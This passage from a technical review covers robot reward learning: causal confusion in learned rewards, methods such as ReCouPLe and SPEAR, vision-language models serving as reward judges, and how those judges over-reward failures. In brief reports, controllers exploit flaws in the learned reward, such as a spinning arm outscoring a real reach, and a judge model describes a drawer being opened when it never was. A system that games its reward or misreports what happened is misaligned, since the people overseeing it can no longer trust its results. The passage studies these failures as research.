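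- **Hidden causes:** In one set of feeding runs, success was 97% when the reward model could observe the food and 4% when it couldn't. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A controller trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information.
- **Complicated causes:** Scratching requires contact, movement and limited force at the same time. The network had every measurement it needed but learned the task well only when the researchers added an input that directly recorded a successful scratch.

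A missing feature can also distort a neural reward model. When the food is hidden from it, the model puts more weight on what it can observe, including joint angles that have nothing to do with feeding, much as the linear robot does.

Neither larger networks nor a penalty for leaving the region covered by the training data reliably helped, and the controller learned to exploit the penalty. Performance also remained poor when Tien and colleagues added comparisons of the latest controller's behaviour over 50 rounds. This result is surprising because Christiano and colleagues had found that asking questions throughout training worked better than asking them all at the start, but Tien and colleagues describe their test as preliminary.

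This failure doesn't always happen. For a simulated running robot, the reward learned from 7,140 or more comparisons was roughly right. The robot's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward network's inputs.

### Using reasons to separate causes from correlations

If every question shows a large red cube and a small blue one, choosing the first doesn't reveal whether size or colour matters. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, from March 2026, adds a reason such as "the cube is larger". Its method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a direction ψ in an abstract space, and a trainable network to turn each trajectory into a point φ in the same space. It then splits φ into two parts:

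φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The method splits each trajectory's representation into a part that lies along the person's reason, ψ, and a part that contains everything else. Training pushes the first part's contribution to the reward to explain the person's choice. The strict version also pushes the second part's contribution to be equal for both trajectories. Suppose ψ is (1, 0), the large red cube is at (1, 1) and the small blue one is at (0, 0). If the reward adds the two coordinates, half of its gap of 2 comes from the second coordinate. Training penalises that half, so the network has to account for the choice through the first coordinate. A looser version only pushes the first part to account for more of the difference than the second.

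The word "larger" doesn't specify which measurements represent size. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could place redness along the "larger" direction and still fit all the data. In the experiments, the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, while the reason stayed the same, so size was the simplest explanation that fit all four tasks.

The table shows how often each reward model ranked new pairs correctly after the researchers swapped the colours. The models learned from camera images, with 500 comparisons per task.

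| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Four tasks, reasons as an extra prediction target | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| Four tasks, ReCouPLe (strict) | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Varying the tasks alone produced much of the improvement. Adding reasons helped further, and separating the two parts helped more than training the network to predict the reason. The gains were smaller when the network received the cubes' size, colour and position as numbers. With those inputs, strict ReCouPLe raised accuracy on picking from 71% to 77% but lowered it on pulling from 91% to 86%.

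The looser version worked better when the reasons varied and the trajectories differed in several ways. In a pushing task where the background colour was misleading, it ranked 79% of pairs correctly, compared with 71% for the strict version and 37% for training on several tasks without reasons. Both versions also led to better controllers than the alternatives on a new task for which they had no comparisons.

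ReCouPLe doesn't need a reason for every answer. With 1,000 numerical comparisons per task and reasons for a quarter of them, the strict version scored 78% on picking with swapped colours, close to the 82% it scored with all the reasons. Using 16 phrasings raised the score to 87%. An annotator would therefore have to make 1,000 choices per task and explain about 250 of them in their own words.

But a program generated all the choices and reasons, and in the cube tasks the stated reason was always the true cause. Real people may not know why they preferred a trajectory, or may name something they noticed afterwards. When Nayak and colleagues collected reasons for off-road drives, adding the reasons helped less than adding a simple penalty on the network. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* acknowledges that reasons may be unreliable or expensive and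 suggests asking for them only where they would help most.

### How to notice each failure

| | Linear reward with a short feature list | Neural reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical failure | Attributes answers to the wrong known feature | Relies on a correlation that later breaks |
| Predictions of new answers | Often poor | Often excellent |
| Effect of more answers | More confidence in the wrong weights | Little benefit unless they break the correlation |
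| Warning sign | Low β under every reward | High learned reward for behaviour the person rejects |

With a linear reward, the robot can often tell from the person's existing answers that it is looking at the wrong features, because a few known features can't explain those answers consistently. It should check for this before asking more questions. A flexible network can nearly always find some reward that fits, so checking for a low β is a much less reliable way to detect the problem. Bobu and colleagues expect that a robot with a richer set of possible rewards would need many varied inputs to rule out all of its wrong explanations.

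For neural rewards, developers can inspect which inputs affect the reward most. In the feeding task, this inspection showed that the reward kept rising as the spoon passed behind the head, when it should have started to fall. Developers can also measure how far the controller's behaviour has moved from the training data. Hiding the food increased that distance about tenfold, but the measure is unreliable because removing irrelevant inputs from the feeding task also increased it. Swapping colours reveals whether a reward relies on colour, but only if someone already suspects that it does.

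A simpler check would be for a household robot to plan the best path under its learned reward and ask the person to compare it with one of their own demonstrations. This requires neither knowing the true reward nor suspecting a particular feature. In the reaching task, the spinning arm scored 45 under the learned reward, while a successful reach scored 3. Anyone watching both could have pointed out the error.

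## Can a vision-language model answer in the person's place?

A person answers only one question when asked to compare the robot's planned path with their own, but most reward-learning methods need dozens or thousands of answers. A vision-language model, which learns from text together with images or video, can judge a recording of a robot against a written instruction, so it could supply those answers in the person's place. Some researchers have the model compare trajectories for one task and train a reward for that task on its answers. Others train a general reward model once, on recordings of many robots, and reuse it for new tasks.

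*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) surveys 114 methods and sorts them by what their output measures: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, how well the current attempt is going, or several of these at once. The distinction matters because a progress score can show that the mug is nearly at the table without showing whether the arm took a path this person would like.

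### Machine answers to single comparisons

RL-VLM-F (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the person in the 2017 training loop with a vision-language model. This model receives a task description and two images and picks the better image. A neural reward model then learns from these choices as it would from a person's.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, started from the RL-VLM-F prompt and found two faults. The answers depended partly on the order of the images, and the model sometimes attributed something in one image to the other. SPEAR has the model analyse each image separately before comparing them, and lets it abstain when it finds no clear difference. Wu and colleagues tested this on pairs of frames from single demonstrations, with five models:

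| Frames apart | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

The models are reliable when the difference is obvious, but the test only covers progress through a demonstration. It doesn't show whether a model would choose the same path for the mug as a particular person would.

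Because an abstention uses up a query just as an answer does, SPEAR trains a small network to predict the probability that the vision-language model will answer, and multiplies each pair's information gain by that probability. A pair worth 0.8 bits with a 25% chance of an answer scores 0.2, while a pair worth 0.4 bits with a 90% chance scores 0.36. In a drawer-opening task with a simulated labeller, choosing pairs by information gain alone led to 21% success, barely better than the 14% from random pairs. Choosing by the chance of an answer led to 70%, and choosing by the product of the two led to 81%. Hejna and Sadigh had earlier run into a similar problem with human labellers, because their ensemble chose pairs whose two options looked identical to people.

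Across six simulated Meta-World tasks, SPEAR finished with a success rate of 88.9% and RL-VLM-F with 65.1%. Choosing questions explains only part of the gap, because SPEAR also begins with a rough reward program, written by a vision-language model, that gets the arm moving towards the right objects. PEBBLE reached only 51.4% in the same test, although its answers came from the true reward and contained no mistakes, so accurate answers are not enough if the robot explores badly.

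Wu and colleagues also compared the two methods on drawer opening without the rough reward. To reach 30% success, SPEAR used 960 queries and RL-VLM-F used 1,640, but they received similar numbers of answers, 676 and 729. SPEAR saved queries almost entirely by avoiding abstentions. Each query took about 30 seconds. Using the model saved human time, but the SPEAR run took 9.1 hours, whereas a person working at the pace of the 2017 contractors could have answered all 960 queries in just over an hour.

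SPEAR also learned three tasks on a real Mobile ALOHA robot, using 500 to 720 machine answers for each. Training took roughly 250 to 365 attempts per task, and someone put the object back by hand after each one. The researchers also had to restrict the arm's workspace and penalise blocked movements, because the arm could press too hard on things when exploring freely.

### Reward models trained once and reused

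A general reward model needs no answers about the new task. But it has to learn what failure looks like, and most robot recordings show successful demonstrations.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) create examples of failure from videos of successful attempts by changing the instruction paired with each video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets 5 out of 5 for that instruction, a middling score for "place pepper in the shelf" and a 1 for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short so that the task is unfinished. Language models wrote the new instructions and a vision-language model checked the scores. Together with real attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' performance, this gave 45,072 training examples. The resulting models take a video of a whole attempt and output a score from 1 to 5.

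Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, used more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many real failures. Their model learns to predict progress, success and which of two recordings is better, by minimising the sum of three losses:

L = L(preference) + L(progress) + L(success)

For progress, frame t of a demonstration with T frames has the target t/T. Six seconds into a 15-second demonstration, the mug task therefore counts as 40% done, even if the person has just paused. This rule makes no sense for a failed attempt, which may advance and then lose ground, so Robometer learns from failures through comparisons. No person answers them. The training program generates them from three rules:

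- A successful attempt beats a failed one at the same task.
- A recording that matches the instruction beats one of a different task.
- A recording played forwards beats one that partly runs backwards.

Liang and colleagues tested the rankings on 976 recordings from scenes that were not in the training data. They scored them with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one. Training on progress alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons gave 0.54, and adding failed attempts gave 0.64. If there are no ties, these scores correspond to about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs in the right order. RoboReward's two models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

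On RoboReward's own benchmark, its larger model had the lowest average error of 22 models, 0.67 points on the five-point scale, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. The general-purpose models in that ranking date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The benchmark is also biased towards GPT-5 mini, which helped to produce the labels. Human annotators saw the model's reasoning when they checked each example, and they discarded examples they disagreed with instead of rescoring them. On the RoboArena attempts, which people scored, RoboReward's training lowered the error only from 0.85 to 0.77, compared with 0.89 to 0.67 overall.

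### What the rewards do for a real robot

Both teams used their models as rewards to improve a robot's existing controller with reinforcement learning. Each figure is the success rate over 20 attempts.

| Task | Before | RoboReward | Robometer | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 50% | Not tested | 75% |
| Opening a drawer | 10% | 80% | Not tested | 90% |
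| One-stage task | 20% | 55% | 85% | Not tested |
| Two-stage task | 20% | 20% | 70% | Not tested |

The top two rows come from Lee and colleagues and the others from Liang and colleagues, who used the smaller RoboReward model. With 20 attempts, the gaps between RoboReward and the person could be due to chance, though both gaps are in the same direction. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model that Google DeepMind trained for robotics, reached only 10% and 45% on the top two tasks. It gave full marks to an attempt that left the drawer closed. When the researchers asked it to describe the recording, it described fingers closing round the handle and pulling, which never happened.

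RoboReward sometimes gave the top score for moving the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer avoided much of this, but it has no access to contact forces or grip firmness, and its training did not cover safety-critical states. It also works from a sample of frames, so it can miss a brief event early in a long task.

These models replaced a modest amount of human effort. Lee and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per task, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts as successes or failures. At four seconds each, this takes about six minutes. The models save more time because nobody has to wait for each attempt to end, although someone still had to reset the scene in Robometer's experiments.

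### Do comparisons suit machine judges too?

When a vision-language model compares two recordings directly, it may reverse the order implied by its separate scores for them. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in 20% of their training pairs. They trust the comparisons and change the scores as little as possible to match. Suppose recordings A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3, but the comparisons rank them, from worst to best, as B, D, A, C. Only D and A are in the wrong order, so both get their average of 2.5, which rounds up to 3.

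The evidence for trusting comparisons comes from 1,000 test items that people had also rated. The rank correlation between the trained model and the people was 0.42 for scores and 0.55 for comparisons, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. RoboReward's correlations were 0.38 and 0.49, and comparisons had a higher correlation than scores for every model tested. Comparisons, which suit people, therefore seem to suit machine judges as well.

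Neither correlation is high enough for the model to stand in for a particular person. Squaring the correlations shows that, with scores, the model's ranks account for about 18% of the variation in people's ranks, and with comparisons, 30%. Some of the remaining variation may come from disagreement among people, which no model could remove. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a biased comparison will overwrite a correct score. Their test of the model as a training signal used generated videos, so it is unknown whether the better agreement with people helps a physical robot.

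### Why bad behaviour scores well

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models will keep over-rewarding bad behaviour until their training data contains more of it. They ran three reward models on real attempts from RoboArena and checked how often each model ranked two attempts in the same order as the human evaluator, which guessing would do half the time. The models matched the evaluator's order on 72 to 77% of pairs for picking and placing, roughly 60 to 65% for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and 52 to 62% for using tools.

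In one recording, a robot poured nuts and some landed outside the plate, but two of the three models kept raising the reward. In another, a lid knocked into a bowl that the instruction had said to avoid, and all three models gave high rewards. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned signs of progress, which nearly always accompany success in demonstrations. The feeding robot in Tien and colleagues' experiments failed for a similar reason. Such a model could also reward a robot for carrying a mug over the laptop, because the mug moves steadily towards the table.

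Manufactured failures fill only part of the gap. In RoboReward, training on them cut the smaller model's error on the whole benchmark from 1.45 to 0.85, but much of that benchmark consists of failures made in the same way. On real attempts scored by people, the error was 0.81 with manufactured failures in the training data and 0.80 without them. Changing a recording's instruction can teach a model to notice the wrong object, but it can't teach the model what a spill looks like if the recordings contain no spills.

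The November survey by Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models and other evaluators on 1,117 recordings, looking for cases where the usual signs of success are misleading. In the mug task, these would be an arm that completes its movement without gripping the mug, a delivery that breaks a rule about the laptop, a mug that reaches the table and then falls over, and a camera view that misses what matters. The survey found the best final scores good enough for choosing between whole attempts or filtering data. Moment-by-moment rewards tracked the time elapsed in the attempt more closely than the actual state of the task, and no evaluator detected that the decisive view was missing. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress.

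Collecting real failures is slow and can be dangerous, because a robot has to act out each one in real time with hardware that may break. Many failures happen in ordinary development, but researchers who train by imitation filter them out. Tian and colleagues want laboratories to release these recordings, which would take little effort. They found that showing a vision-language model videos of real failures in its prompt worked better than describing the failures in words, and led to fewer serious false positives. Researchers could stage spills with cold water and a broken laptop, but the scarcest cases, such as repeated collisions with a person, will remain scarce because nobody should stage them.

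### A hundred human answers

In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) use a small number of human comparisons to choose among machine-written rewards. They worked with a Unitree G1 humanoid on three tasks: packing a box, inserting a bottle into a carrier, and passing a plate from one hand to the other.

1. One expert compared 100 pairs of attempts, looking at whether the robot did the task and how cleanly, smoothly and safely it moved.
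2. GPT-5.5 wrote 12 possible reward sequences for each attempt, with a reward for every sampled frame.
3. A program selected one sequence per attempt, so that the attempts' total rewards agreed with as many of the expert's answers as possible.
4. A smaller vision-language model learned to predict the selected rewards, and then scored all later attempts.

The robot's controller learned from short stretches of these attempts. A stretch counted as good if its reward was in the top 30% of stretches that started from similar-looking situations. After two rounds of 100 attempts per task, success rose from 93% to 100% on the box, from 70% to 98% on the bottle and from 53% to 96% on the plate. A variant that kept only the best whole attempts reached about 84% on the plate, so the failures contained useful information.

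It is unclear how much the expert's answers contributed. A hundred answers carry at most 100 bits, while choosing one of 12 sequences for each of 200 attempts takes about 717 bits (200 × log₂ 12). The selection can also fit almost any answer. Suppose the 12 totals for attempt A range from 50 to 70 and those for attempt B from 55 to 75. The program can pick 70 for A and 55 for B if the expert prefers A, or 50 and 75 if the expert prefers B. Since the 100 pairs cover about 200 attempts, most attempts appear in only one pair, and nothing else restricts the choice. Agreement with the expert is therefore weak evidence that the selected rewards are right. Chen and colleagues did not train another reward without the expert's choices to compare with this one.

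People had also given the model a prompt for each task before it wrote any rewards. The prompt listed milestones with scores, and failures that set the reward to zero. Each task had two hours of demonstrations by a person in a virtual-reality headset.

### From answering to checking

When a vision-language model does the judging, people no longer have to watch and compare every pair. They still write instructions and scoring rules, reset scenes and keep the robot from doing damage, and they now also have to check whether the model's judgments are correct.

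Checking a model's answers against a person's can take as long as teaching the robot from that person's answers directly. If the model agrees with the person on about 80% of comparisons, estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 60 of the person's answers. At 33 seconds per mug comparison, that is more than half an hour. Bıyık and Sadigh's simulated car already drove sensibly after about 70 answers. The check is worthwhile if the same model will judge comparisons for many tasks, but it can miss rare errors. An error that affects 1% of comparisons has a 55% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 60.

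Using a model as the judge also assumes that its idea of good behaviour matches the user's. "Bring me the coffee" doesn't specify whether the robot should risk the laptop or a spill, and the model will give the same answer for two people who would choose differently. If those two people disagree on 30% of comparisons, the model must be wrong at least 15% of the time, averaged over both, however capable it is. Collecting more answers from the model doesn't help, because they repeat the same preference, and any consistent bias in them becomes part of the reward.

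The user could put their preferences into the instruction, as the scoring rules in CLIFT allow. But they would then have to state how much tilt a few centimetres of clearance is worth, which is what makes rewards hard to write by hand. It seems better to let the model judge whether the mug arrived upright, and ask the person only for the few comparisons that weigh tilt against clearance. CLIFT comes closest to this division of labour, but its expert applied the researchers' criteria, not a personal preference.
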